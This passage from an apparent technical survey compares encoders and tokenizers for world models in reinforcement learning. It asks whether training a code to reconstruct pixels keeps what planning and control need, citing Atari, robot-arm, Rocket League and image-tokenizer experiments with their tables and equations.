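| Breakout | 83.7 | 132.5 |
| Road Runner | 9,614.6 | 20,673.2 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034.4 | 288.1 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 4,702 |
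| Mean of 26 games (random play = 0, human = 1) | 1.05 | 1.46 |

DIAMOND scored higher on 18 games and IRIS on 8. Alonso and colleagues say that small details matter in the first three games in the table, which fits the imagined sequences. But they say this while discussing the scores, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

The larger difficulty is that the whole world model changed. DIAMOND has no code, but it also predicts differently from IRIS and trains on a different loss. The swaps occurred in imagined frames, where every token is a prediction. Even if the encoder always gave enemies and rewards different tokens, a transformer that sometimes chose the wrong one would produce the same flicker. Encoding and decoding real frames, with no prediction in between, would separate these explanations. The comparison shows that the agent usually did better with DIAMOND, but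 not whether IRIS's encoder lost the distinction between enemies and rewards.

The results for STORM are also a reason for caution, since compressing frames into codes evidently does not hurt performance in every game. STORM predicts VAE codes, and its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 0.636, close to DIAMOND's 0.641 and above IRIS's 0.501.

*Objects Matter* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) kept STORM and added descriptions of individual objects to its input. A person marks the important objects in six frames per game. Cutie, a pretrained network that tracks objects through video, finds them in every later frame and describes each one with 2,048 numbers. The new agent, OC-STORM, compresses these descriptions with a separate VAE and uses them along with the usual code for the whole frame.

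OC-STORM beat a rerun of STORM on 18 of the 26 Atari games, and the mean human-normalized score rose from 114 to 135 percent. The gain came from the 15 games in which objects carry all the key information, where the mean rose from 117 to 143 percent. In the other 11 games, the mean fell slightly, from 130 to 124 percent. In Gopher, for example, the agent has to know the shape of a tunnel, which is hard to describe as an object, and the score fell from 5,307 to 4,457.

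Zhang and colleagues expected a larger improvement in Hollow Knight, a game with detailed, moving scenery, in which they trained agents to fight individual bosses. The win rate rose from 5 to 48 percent against one boss and from 67 to 100 percent against another. Against a third, it fell from 70 to 55 percent, although the average reward rose. Each figure comes from three training runs.

These gains don't show that STORM's own code lacked the objects. OC-STORM has three advantages: a person specifies which objects matter, a large pretrained network finds them, and that network receives the original high-resolution frame, while STORM's encoder receives a 64 × 64 copy. Zhang and colleagues say that Atari's graphics are simple enough for STORM and DreamerV3 to simulate almost perfectly. If so, some of the Atari gain probably comes from information that was present in STORM's code but slow to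 learn from.

### Changing what the decoder has to draw

In the linear model, clutter alone doesn't push a small object out of the code, because the threshold doesn't depend on the number of other directions. But a real code has a limited size. DreamerV3 and STORM encode each frame as 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which can carry at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits. A video of street traffic can easily use all of them, so any bits spent on the background leave fewer for the object.

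Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, tested this on six control tasks, replacing the plain backgrounds with driving videos. Their agent, Segmentation Dreamer, is a slightly modified DreamerV3. It still receives the full image, but its decoder reconstructs only the parts that matter, with everything else blacked out. In the simplest version, the simulator supplies exact masks for these parts.

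Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks with the videos. The version with exact masks generally did about as well as ordinary DreamerV3 does without videos. Kim and colleagues also tested their agent on six robot manipulation tasks, using approximate masks from a segmentation network fine-tuned on ten labeled examples. It did better overall than four earlier methods, with a larger advantage where the object was small, such as the button on a coffee machine. The results are learning curves from four training runs per task.

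This experiment isolates the training objective better than the others in this section. The exact-mask version has the same encoder input, code size and policy training as DreamerV3, and only the reconstruction target differs. Approximate masks also test the opposite case, because they sometimes omit a robot's limb. When Kim and colleagues trained the decoder on these faulty targets, its reconstructions lost the limbs too. They then ignored the error at pixels where a second decoder disagreed with the mask, and the limbs reappeared. The score rose from 486 to 619 for a running robot and from 557 to 730 for a walking robot told to run.

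The decoder's reconstruction target therefore strongly affects what the agent can do. The experiment doesn't show how ordinary DreamerV3 failed. Its code may have lacked information about the robot, or it may have included that information along with so much about the traffic that the dynamics model and the policy couldn't learn from it. Making the masks also requires someone to know which parts of the image matter. On the running task, the exact-mask agent did worse than DreamerV3 did without videos, probably because the mask covered only the robot's body and left out the ground it pushes against.

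*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) lets the agent learn its own mask. Before encoding a frame, the agent divides it into an 8 × 8 grid and dims the cells it predicts will be unimportant. The decoder reconstructs only the dimmed image. One extra loss rewards the agent for dimming as much as possible, and another keeps it from blacking out everything by requiring it to identify the action taken between two frames.

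Islam and Huber replaced the backgrounds of six tasks with photographs that changed at random on every step. TaskSense's mean score over five runs per task was 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Most of the gain came from three tasks. The largest gain was on a task where a two-legged robot runs, with TaskSense scoring 531 and DreamerV3 scoring 286. Both agents nearly failed on two other tasks. TaskSense scored 140 and DreamerV3 125 at balancing a pole on a cart, and they scored 1.9 and 0.7 with a hopping robot.

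On plain backgrounds, however, DreamerV3 scored higher, with a mean of 777 against 708 for TaskSense. On the running task TaskSense scored 474 against 724, so the mask probably hides something useful there, although Islam and Huber describe the overall result as matching DreamerV3. When they restored full-image reconstruction but kept the mask on the encoder's input, performance on the two distracting tasks they tested fell less than when they removed the action loss or the randomness in the mask. The gains therefore do not come only from a better reconstruction target. TaskSense shows that the agent did better under distraction, but its only evidence about the code is pictures of which parts of the image the mask keeps, mainly the robot's legs.

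### Text and faces in image tokenizers

Testing the tokenizer without an agent shows the effect of size more directly. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) passed images through the encoders and decoders of existing image tokenizers and checked whether small words and faces remained recognizable. They chose words and faces because standard software can recognize both. The test uses 76,126 words that a text-recognition network reads correctly in the original images, so errors on the reconstructions come mainly from the tokenizer.

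The table gives the percentage of words that the network read exactly right. The factor after each name shows how many times smaller the grid of codes is than the image, along each side. The first row shows the effect of resizing the image without encoding it.

| Tokenizer | Small text, 256 × 256 | Medium text, 256 × 256 | Large text, 256 × 256 | Small text, 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86.1 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 95.2 |
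| FLUX.1-dev, 8× | 50.7 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 83.7 |
| SD-XL, 8× | 6.9 | 24.8 | 70.9 | 31.4 |
| LlamaGen, 8× | 4.4 | 17.9 | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| LlamaGen, 16× | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 3.3 |

Every tokenizer lost more of the small text than of the large text. SD-XL's tokenizer preserved about 70% of large words and 7% of small ones. The tokenizers also preserved small faces less well than faces overall. On a scale where 1 means a face-recognition network detects no difference from the original, small faces scored 0.52 with FLUX, compared with 0.76 for faces of all sizes. With SD-XL, the scores were 0.18 and 0.42.

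This is the clearest evidence here that the tokenizer itself loses information, because no policy or dynamics model is involved. But as with the missing road tiles in Car Racing, the evidence comes only from the decoder's images. A word is also readable only if many fine strokes are right at once, so a code that makes text unreadable may still be enough for a controller that needs only an object's location.

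Average pixel error is a poor measure of these losses. The UniTok tokenizer preserved 13.5 percent of the small words, almost twice as many as SD-XL's tokenizer, although UniTok's average pixel error was higher.

### What it costs to get the detail back

The table also supports a defense of reconstruction, which is that a code that loses small things needs more pixels and more room. Increasing the resolution from 256 to 1,024 raised FLUX's accuracy on small text from 51 to 84 percent. Halving LlamaGen's compression factor, with the same architecture, raised its accuracy on large text from 12 to 66 percent. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to the training data, which raised accuracy over all sizes by only one or two percentage points, while halving the compression factor raised it from 3 to 26 percent.

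Downsampling less or using a higher-resolution image makes the code much longer. At 16× downsampling, a 256 × 256 image has a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 code positions. At 8× it has 1,024, and a 1,024 × 1,024 image at 8× has 16,384. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so going from 256 positions to 16,384 multiplies the comparisons by about 4,000, and this increase applies to every frame a world model generates.

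A model that predicts pixels directly, without a VAE's code, can still lose detail. When Alonso and colleagues applied DIAMOND, one such model, to the shooting game Counter-Strike, they shrank the frames from 280 × 150 to 56 × 30 pixels for prediction and trained a second model to enlarge the results.

A better-designed tokenizer can preserve more detail without lengthening the encoding. Wu and colleagues tested two video tokenizers that both compress by 8× in time and 16× along each side of the frame. One preserved 17.4 percent of small words and the other 0.45 percent.

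A third option is to lower the decoder variance, which lowers the threshold for keeping a detail. In the linear model with a KL weight of 1, suppose a small object's direction has a variance of 0.5. At a decoder variance of 1 the code drops the object, and at 0.1 it uses 1.2 bits for it. But the change also adds 1.7 bits to every direction that was already in the code. If a cluttered background accounts for 500 of those directions, the code needs about 830 more bits for the background in order to keep 1.2 bits about the object. This increase is manageable when the background is plain, but a cluttered background would exceed a code limited to 160 bits, and those bits would go to the background first because its variances are larger.

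Higher resolution has the same limitation. Doubling a frame's width and height gives the object four times as many pixels, which can lift it above a fixed threshold. But the background also gets four times as many, so the order of the two doesn't change.

Even when the code has room for both the object and the clutter, the clutter can do harm later. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) measured this with probes in an environment where a geometric shape appears over random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the object's shape, size and color predictably, but its position is random at every step and so useless for prediction. The probes read each property from the code of the current frame, and again after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead without new frames.

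DreamerV3's state contained the random position almost exactly, but information about the shape, which was predictable, collapsed during the imagined steps. The encoder had found the object, and the dynamics model lost the information. The R2-Dreamer agent, which did well with tiny objects on plain backgrounds, was already losing information when it encoded the frame, so removing the decoder does not guarantee that an agent can handle clutter.

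*MotionJEPA* (2026) provides further evidence of this by training a decoder on frozen codes from LeWorldModel, which learns without reconstructing anything. The decoded images often showed the static scene clearly but the moving objects only weakly. The decoder could itself neglect small objects because it learns from pixels, but probes for the objects' physical state gave results consistent with the images.

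Zhang and colleagues' own model, StarWM, separates the object from the background before the dynamics model receives either. It learns to locate the object by identifying the agent's actions and finding content that persists from frame to frame. A separate VAE helps draw the rest of the image but plays no part in prediction. In the test environment, StarWM kept the shape, size and color almost perfectly through all 15 imagined steps and discarded most of the information about the random position.

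StarWM's filter can also remove the goal. When an arm had to reach a motionless target, StarWM scored 690 with random background frames but 391 with continuous video, because the video persists from frame to frame just as the target does. Adding reward prediction to the filter's training signals raised the score with continuous video to 789. In a task with a ball that moves only when pulled, StarWM scored about 100 with either background, and adding reward prediction raised the score to about 300. Like TaskSense, StarWM selects regions on an 8 × 8 grid, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be too coarse for tiny objects.

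## Whether better reconstruction means a more useful code

Reconstruction error could be a useful rule of thumb for choosing an encoder, even though a low error doesn't guarantee that the code keeps what a task needs. It is quick to measure, while training a world model or a policy on every candidate encoder takes hours or days. The rule works only if encoders that reconstruct better also tend to support better predictions and decisions.

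### Where the useful variation lies

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that they often don't. They computed the principal directions of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained classifiers on filtered copies of the images. When the copies contained only the highest-variance directions, which hold 90 percent of the pixel variance, the classifier was 45 percent accurate. When they contained only the lowest-variance directions, which hold 20 percent, it was 55 percent accurate. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.)

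A linear VAE keeps the high-variance directions first, so this result suggests that a short code will be poor for recognizing objects. Keeping the low-variance directions instead wouldn't necessarily help, because a short code has no room for most of them. In natural images the variance falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so far more directions have low variance than high variance.

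To measure the conflict, Balestriero and LeCun analyzed a linear encoder $V$ that serves a classifier $W$ and a decoder $Z$ at the same time. With the images in the columns of $X$ and their labels in $Y$, the loss is

$$\|W^\top V^\top X - Y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\|^2$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only classification counts, and as $\lambda$ grows, the best encoder approaches principal component analysis. For a code of $K$ numbers, the best encoder is the same at every $\lambda$ only if the $K$ main patterns of similarity among the images are also the $K$ main patterns among their labels. None of the tested datasets met this condition exactly.

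The two goals still agreed well for images without backgrounds, even when the code was only a fifth as long as the image. The agreement was weaker when the same kind of photograph had to be sorted into 100 classes instead of 10. It was weakest for TinyImageNet, where full agreement required a code as long as the image. This fits the earlier results on clutter, where DreamerV3 did well on plain backgrounds but failed on driving videos.

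Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of nonlinear autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained one of each pair only to reconstruct the images and the other with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. Reconstruction error therefore could not be used to distinguish codes that were good for classification from poor ones, even though one code could be good for both reconstruction and classification. They add that a code can serve both goals only if it is large enough, and that the size needed grows with image resolution and background complexity.

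In the same study, autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly. A developer who stops training once the reconstructions look good may therefore stop before the encoder has learned much of what a classifier needs. Corrupting the input can change how strongly training favors high-variance directions, depending on the type of corruption. In the linear analysis, training the autoencoder to fill in masked patches could improve the code for classification, but adding Gaussian noise to the pixels provably made no difference.

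These results all concern naming the object in a photograph. Controlling a robot arm may depend more on where its gripper is, and moving the gripper can change many pixels, so the results may not apply to control.

### One robot world model, six encoders

Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, studied this question using Bridge V2, a dataset of about 60,000 demonstrations by a real robot arm. For each encoder, they trained one world model, a diffusion transformer that predicts the codes of future frames from earlier codes and the robot's actions. They kept the data, training schedule and main network the same across encoders.

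Three of the encoders come from autoencoders trained mainly to reconstruct pixels: the Stable Diffusion 3 VAE, Cosmos, and VA-VAE. VA-VAE's training also aligns its code with the features of a pretrained vision model. The other three are semantic encoders, which were trained on large datasets without having to reconstruct pixels. V-JEPA 2.1 was trained on video, Web-DINO on web images, and SigLIP 2 on images with captions.

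Nilaksh and colleagues used three groups of measures, including one for the quality of the generated video and one for the codes themselves. To test the codes, for example, they trained a network to infer the robot's action from the codes before and after it, and scored the network by the correlation between the predicted and actual actions.

The last group covers planning and policies. The planning test searches for the actions whose predicted codes are closest to the codes of a real recording. The error is the distance between the actions it finds and the ones the robot took. The search starts centered on the robot's actions, so it tests whether the model's predictions keep the search near them, which is easier than finding them from scratch.

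In the policy test, OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, ran inside each world model. The policy receives a generated frame and outputs an action, and the world model then generates the next frame. OpenVLA attempted 20 tasks eight times each. A run counted as a success only if two vision-language models both labeled its video successful.

The table gives results for the small version of the world model. The reconstruction column, calculated from the reported scores, shows how well each encoder and decoder rebuild real frames, without any prediction. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error.

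| Encoder | Reconstruction (dB) | Policy success | Action recovery, 1 step | Planning error, 1 step | Planning error, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 VAE | 34.1 | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.111 | 0.612 |
| VA-VAE | 30.2 | 0.175 | 0.549 | 0.097 | 0.543 |
| Cosmos | 27.0 | 0.244 | 0.626 | 0.112 | 0.661 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 29.2 | 0.344 | 0.829 | 0.084 | 0.424 |
| Web-DINO | 28.3 | 0.212 | 0.820 | 0.090 | 0.474 |
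| SigLIP 2 | 26.8 | 0.325 | 0.772 | 0.082 | 0.523 |

The Stable Diffusion VAE reconstructed frames best but had the lowest policy success. Its advantage in reconstruction also disappeared in the world model's predicted frames, which scored between 17 and 18 decibels with every encoder, so prediction errors outweighed the differences in reconstruction.

Poor reconstruction did not help either. Cosmos rebuilt frames almost as badly as SigLIP 2 and had the highest four-step planning error. Encoder type predicted performance better than reconstruction error did. The three semantic encoders had the highest action recovery and the lowest planning errors.

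The two types of encoder are less clearly separated on policy success, since Web-DINO scored below Cosmos. On average, the semantic encoders scored 9.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 2.5 to 17.7. That interval reflects variation among the 20 tasks, but not how much the result might change with three other encoders of each type or with new training runs.

Nilaksh and colleagues also noticed different kinds of error in the videos. With the VAE and Cosmos, the model sometimes changed objects in the scene, such as a basket or a towel, and produced a coherent video of the wrong scene. With V-JEPA 2.1, the model correctly showed a drawer opening, but not far enough.

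### How much a larger predictor changes

Repeating the experiment with a much larger transformer largely eliminated the difference in policy success. Success with the Stable Diffusion VAE rose from 0.169 to 0.350, the same as with V-JEPA 2.1, whose score barely changed. Success with Cosmos rose to 0.406, the highest of any encoder. In scenes with added distracting objects, the larger transformer raised success with the VAE from 0.287 to 0.675, while success with V-JEPA 2.1 stayed near 0.57.

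The planning gap remained. The one-step error was 0.120 for the VAE and 0.132 for Cosmos, compared with 0.087 to 0.093 for the full semantic codes. Nilaksh and colleagues say the two tests gave different results because the policy uses decoded frames, which became much more realistic as the VAE's world model grew, while the planner compares codes directly.

This suggests that the VAE's code had not lost most of what the policy needed, since enlarging the predictor can't restore information that the encoder removed. The low action recovery supports the same conclusion. If the decoder can rebuild a frame at 34 decibels, the code almost certainly contains the position of a robot arm, which covers many pixels. The network used to recover the action apparently had difficulty extracting it. Much of the VAE's disadvantage therefore seems to come from information being hard to read rather than missing,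 a distinction made in the first section.

The policy score also has a weakness as a measure of the world model. It counts successes in generated video, but Nilaksh and colleagues did not compare them with the policy's success on a real robot. An accurate world model should show a failure when the real robot would fail, so a higher score could partly reflect a simulation that shows too many successes. The judges are also noisy. In one set of eight videos of almonds being poured into a pot, one judge counted eight successes and the other counted two.

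### Other differences between the encoders

The two types of encoder differ in size and training data as well as training objective. The semantic encoders have about 300 to 430 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the VAE encoders. A large encoder trained on varied video might produce a good code for robots even if its objective included reconstruction.

The decoders differ too. Nilaksh and colleagues trained the decoder for the semantic codes on Bridge V2 itself, while the VAEs kept their native decoders. This could have helped the semantic encoders in the policy test, where OpenVLA takes decoded frames as input. The difference in decoders can't explain the action recovery results or the planning errors of the full semantic codes, because neither test uses a decoder.

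The codes also differ in size. All the world models work with 256 positions per frame, but Cosmos has 16 numbers at each position and V-JEPA 2.1 has 1,024. The full V-JEPA code has 262,144 numbers, more than the 196,608 color values in the frame. It hardly compresses the frame, so it doesn't have to lose as much information.

One of their additional experiments removed the difference in size by compressing Web-DINO's features to 16 numbers per position, the same as Cosmos. The semantic features then had no clear advantage in the policy test, with a success rate of 0.256 against 0.244 for Cosmos, well within the margin of error. They kept an advantage in planning, with a four-step error of 0.555 against 0.661. The encoders still differ in parameters and training data, so the objective may not fully explain the planning result.

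VA-VAE, a VAE whose code is aligned with pretrained features, provides a second hint. It had a lower planning error than the other two pixel-trained encoders, but its policy success was barely higher than the Stable Diffusion VAE's.

### The bottleneck and the reconstruction target

A VAE combines a bottleneck with a reconstruction target, normally the pixels. Nilaksh and colleagues came close to separating the two when they compressed the semantic features to 96 numbers per position. Their compressor is a VAE-style autoencoder with a KL penalty of weight $10^{-4}$, but it learns to reconstruct the semantic features rather than pixels. A separate decoder learns to turn the compressed code into pixels, and its loss does not affect the code.

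| Encoder | Policy success, full code | Policy success, 96 numbers | 4-step planning error, full code | 4-step planning error, 96 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.344 | 0.362 | 0.424 | 0.548 |
| Web-DINO | 0.212 | 0.300 | 0.474 | 0.531 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.325 | 0.331 | 0.523 | 0.537 |

Policy success did not fall for any of the three, so a KL-regularized bottleneck is compatible with good policy success in the small world model. The low scores of the ordinary VAEs need another explanation, and the pixel target and the differences in encoder size and data are all plausible. If Web-DINO's improvement is real, it must come from a code that is easier to predict or decode, because compression can't add information about the frame.

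The bottleneck looks less favorable in planning. Compression raised V-JEPA 2.1's four-step error from 0.424 to 0.548, erasing its advantage over VA-VAE (0.543). Its one-step error rose only from 0.084 to 0.089, so the harm showed up mainly when the model had to predict several steps. For SigLIP 2, the four-step change was smaller than the margin of error.

Compression may have removed fine details of the robot's motion, or it may have kept them but made them a smaller part of the distance between codes, which the planner measures by treating every number in the code alike. Action recovery could help distinguish these explanations, but Nilaksh and colleagues ran that test only on the full codes. They also changed the code's size and added the KL penalty at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change raised the error. The size is the more likely cause because the penalty is so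 small.

A much tighter bottleneck can still preserve enough information for some kinds of planning. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompACT, which encodes an image as 8 or 16 tokens of 16 bits each. Eight tokens hold 128 bits, fewer than the 160 bits in DreamerV3's code. A small network learns to summarize the features of DINOv3, a frozen semantic encoder, in these tokens. The decoder generates a plausible detailed image consistent with the tokens instead of trying to recover the original pixels, so it can invent textures and shadows.

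Kim and colleagues used the tokens in a world model for robot navigation. The planner searches for movements that lead to a goal image, and the error measures how far the planned path is from the recorded one. RECON and SCAND are navigation datasets.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per image | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion VAE | 784 | 1.262 | 1.065 | 178.8 |
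| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.7 |
| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.5 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.8 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | 4.8 |

The VAE's code gave the most accurate plans on both datasets. With eight tokens, the error was 9 percent higher on RECON, a small increase given that planning was 37 times faster, but 31 percent higher on SCAND. Part of the speedup came from a faster method of generating tokens, and the rest from having fewer of them. So a large code trained on pixels can support good planning, and its main drawback here was that planning took much longer.

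For a short code, what the tokens encode matters more. CompACT with 8 tokens beat FlexTok with 64, although FlexTok was designed for realistic image generation and differs in several ways. In a cleaner comparison within CompACT, Kim and colleagues let the tokenizer's training adjust DINOv3 instead of keeping it frozen, and the path error on RECON rose from 1.330 to 1.472. Reconstruction also got worse, so the two measures agreed in this case.

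That test measured reconstruction with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. FID measures realism rather than accuracy, so a decoder that replaced a red traffic light with an equally realistic green one could score well. "Better reconstruction" can therefore mean more realistic images or more accurate ones, and the difference matters for the next case.

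### Sharper frames, faster drift

A world model feeds its own predictions back into itself, so small errors accumulate and the generated video drifts away from anything realistic. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) studied how the code affects this drift. Their system simulates Rocket League, a game in which cars play soccer, for four players at once. They compared codes on a single player's view, training a new billion-parameter world model on each code.

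Their standard encoder compresses the features of a frozen DINOv3. They compared it with an encoder of the same architecture trained from scratch as part of the autoencoder, and with a third version also trained to match DINOv3's features. None of the three has a KL penalty or adds noise to the code, so the comparison tests how the encoder learned its features, not the effect of the VAE's penalty. The video distance in the table works like FID but compares short clips, and lower is better.

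| Encoder | Reconstruction (dB) | Video distance, reconstructed | Video distance, predicted 4 seconds ahead | Drift over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv3 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 163.1 | 1.0 |
| From scratch | 32.2 | 23.2 | 375.0 | 1.7 |
| From scratch, matched to DINOv3 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 271.5 | 1.3 |

The encoder trained from scratch reconstructed real video better by both measures, but its world model generated much worse video and drifted 1.7 times as much. Matching DINOv3's features reduced the harm. By FID, however, the frozen encoder's reconstructions were already better (5.4 against 13.1), so part of its lead in single-frame realism comes from the decoder. The video distance is stronger evidence because the order of the encoders on that measure changes between reconstruction and prediction.

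Hu and colleagues think that DINOv3's features are smoother, so that similar situations have similar codes. A slightly wrong prediction would then still correspond to a realistic scene, and the model could continue from it. They did not test this explanation separately. But they found that the exact form of compression matters little, since even a random projection of DINOv3's features gave predictions nearly as good as the learned one.

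In other comparisons, better reconstruction brought no benefit. An encoder that produced 20 codes per second instead of 10 rebuilt the video more accurately, but the predictions were about equally good. World models that predict pixels directly have no encoder, so they lose nothing to compression. With the same total number of training steps, two such models generated far less realistic frames, with FIDs of 81 and 105 compared with 10.7 for the standard code. The players' commands were also harder to recognize in these models' video.

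The pixel result may depend on the game and the training budget. DIAMOND, the pixel-based world model from the last section, did better than the token-based IRIS on most Atari games. Apart from the test of the players' commands, these results measure how realistic the video looks. Hu and colleagues did not train agents on the different codes, so although a sharper code can be harder to predict, we don't know whether an agent would play worse with it.

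### When reconstruction and control improve together

Reconstruction and usefulness don't have to conflict. In *RepWAM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video tokenizer both to reconstruct frames and to match the features of a frozen vision model. They then used the tokenizer in a model that predicts future video and a robot's actions. They compared the tokenizer with the VAE of WAN2.2, a video generator, and with ViTok, which appears to be their own design without the feature-matching loss.

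The tokenizer trained with the matching loss reconstructed images and video slightly better than ViTok. The score rose from 28.65 to 28.90 decibels on 256 × 256 ImageNet images and from 35.52 to 36.03 on video clips. The accuracy of predicted robot actions also rose, from 16.3 to 18.8 on familiar tasks and from 13.8 to 14.2 on new ones. The new tokenizer also reconstructed images better than the WAN2.2 VAE, but the VAE had the higher decibel score on video.

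The difference in control was larger. On 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, replacing the WAN2.2 VAE with the new tokenizer raised the average success rate from 78.0 to 86.6 percent in the easy setting and from 76.0 to 83.1 percent in the hard one. Wang and colleagues also tried all three tokenizers on a real robot that had to pick up fruit. In ten attempts with each, the robot succeeded three times with the new tokenizer, twice with the WAN2.2 VAE and once with ViTok. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the tokenizers.

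These gains don't show that better reconstruction caused better control, because the matching loss changed the code in ways that could have improved both. In the Rocket League study, a similar loss lowered the reconstruction score from 32.2 to 31.4 decibels but improved the predictions. The same kind of training change can therefore make the code more useful whether reconstruction improves or worsens. One would expect this from Balestriero and LeCun's pairs of autoencoders, in which a code with enough room could serve a second goal without worsening reconstruction.

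Medical imaging provides an example outside robotics of codes that are useful and also allow faithful reconstruction. *MedVAE* (2025) describes six autoencoders, trained on 1,052,730 medical images, that compress large scans so that other models can learn from the codes instead of the full images. On tasks from 20 datasets, the codes preserved clinically relevant features and made the later models up to 70 times faster. The decoders could also restore the high-resolution images with high fidelity.

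Medical images are a demanding test because a diagnosis can depend on a small detail of a large scan. Because the tasks vary, the codes are less likely to suit only one kind of diagnosis. But a code that does well on 20 datasets could still discard a rare or very small abnormality that none of those tasks required. A hospital that wanted to rely on the codes to detect such an abnormality would have to test them on scans that contain it.

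## Training the encoder for something other than pixels

In the linear example, the code kept the passing cloud before the warning light because squared pixel error treats every pixel alike. A different loss can reverse this order. If the loss multiplies the error along one direction by a weight $w$, the earlier calculation holds with $w\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, and the code keeps the direction only if

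$$w\lambda > \beta\sigma^2$$

The cloud had a variance of 40.96 and the light 1, so the code keeps the light before the cloud if errors in the light count more than 41 times as much. Nobody can set such weights by hand for every fact in a scene, so in practice they come indirectly from a pretrained network, rewards, what the model can predict about the future, or a robot's own sensors.

### Perceptual losses inside a VAE

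The smallest change keeps the VAE and replaces part of the pixel error. A perceptual loss runs the original frame and the reconstruction through a pretrained image network and compares the resulting features. An adversarial loss trains a second network to tell reconstructions from real images, and penalizes the decoder for reconstructions that look unreal. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, studied the objective

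$$\alpha N(x,\hat x) + (1-\alpha)\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \beta R$$

where $N$ is the perceptual or adversarial loss. They rescaled the two reconstruction terms during training so that $\alpha$ sets each one's share of the gradient.

They proved that, on a suitable common scale, the lowest possible rate under a perceptual loss is no higher than under pixel error. A small change in the pixels can change the features only by a limited amount, so a reconstruction that is close in pixels is also close in features, but one that is close in features can still be far off in pixels. The perceptual loss therefore accepts more reconstructions, and the code can carry less information. In their experiments, the rate fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, at all five KL weights and in every configuration they tried.

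The information the code drops depends on the network that computes the features. If the features differ strongly between a red light and a green one, the loss penalizes errors in the light's color heavily. An adversarial loss offers less protection, because a light of the wrong color can look just as real. Strano and colleagues measured how much information the code carries and how evenly it is spread across the code's numbers, but not which facts the code keeps or whether a controller can use them. They note that latent diffusion systems already combine these losses with pixel error. SD-XL is one such system, and its tokenizer still made 93 percent of small words unreadable in the test described earlier.

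### Predicting rewards and values

MuZero, a game-playing agent, has no decoder. It encodes an observation, predicts how the code changes over the next $K$ moves, and learns by minimizing

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell(\hat r_{t+k}, r_{t+k}) + \ell(\hat v_{t+k}, v_{t+k}) + \ell(\hat\pi_{t+k}, \pi_{t+k})\big]$$

Each $\ell$ measures the error in predicting the reward $r$, the value $v$, or the distribution over moves $\pi$ that a search through possible continuations recommends. According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), training on these predictions was enough for superhuman performance in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. A code can therefore support excellent play without any training to reproduce the board.

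A fact affects this loss only if it changes a reward, a value or a recommended move. The encoder can therefore discard the cloud, but it is trained to keep the color of a traffic light, even while the car is still approaching, because the value of driving on depends on that color.

TD-MPC2, the continuous-control agent tested earlier, also predicts rewards and values. It leaves the recommended moves out of the encoder's training and adds to the loss the squared error between the predicted next code and the code the encoder produces from the next observation. This term lets the encoder learn at every step, even where the reward is always zero.

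Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, whose bisimulation distance appeared earlier, use rewards to decide how far apart two codes should be. For a pair of stored observations $i$ and $j$, their encoder minimizes

$$\big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\big)^2$$

The distance between two observations' codes must match the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between the predicted distributions over their next codes. The loss uses the actions in the data instead of the maximum over all actions. If every reward in the data is zero, giving every observation the same code is a perfect solution, as it is for bisimulation itself.

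Any encoder that learns only from rewards has some form of this problem. An episode that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit about the outcome, however many frames it contains. MuZero reduces the problem by attaching a value and a recommended move to every position, and it can play a huge number of simulated games. A robot that learns by moving real objects can't collect nearly as much experience.

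### Balancing rewards against pixels

Dreamer trains its code on both pixels and rewards, but the two signals differ greatly in size. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, write its loss as

$$w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d$$

for observations, rewards and dynamics, where $L_d$ is the KL term. The weights are usually about equal. But $L_o$ adds up the errors of thousands of pixel values, while $L_r$ is the error of a single number, and in their measurements $L_r$ was about a hundred times smaller.

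A larger reward weight $w_r$ can make the best code keep the rare 12-pixel light from the section on sequences. Dropping the light was better by only 0.0014 nats per step, and each unit of reward weight adds 0.0005 nats in favor of keeping it, so raising $w_r$ from 1 to 4 is enough. The change affects only facts that predict reward, so the code would still drop a decorative light of the same size.

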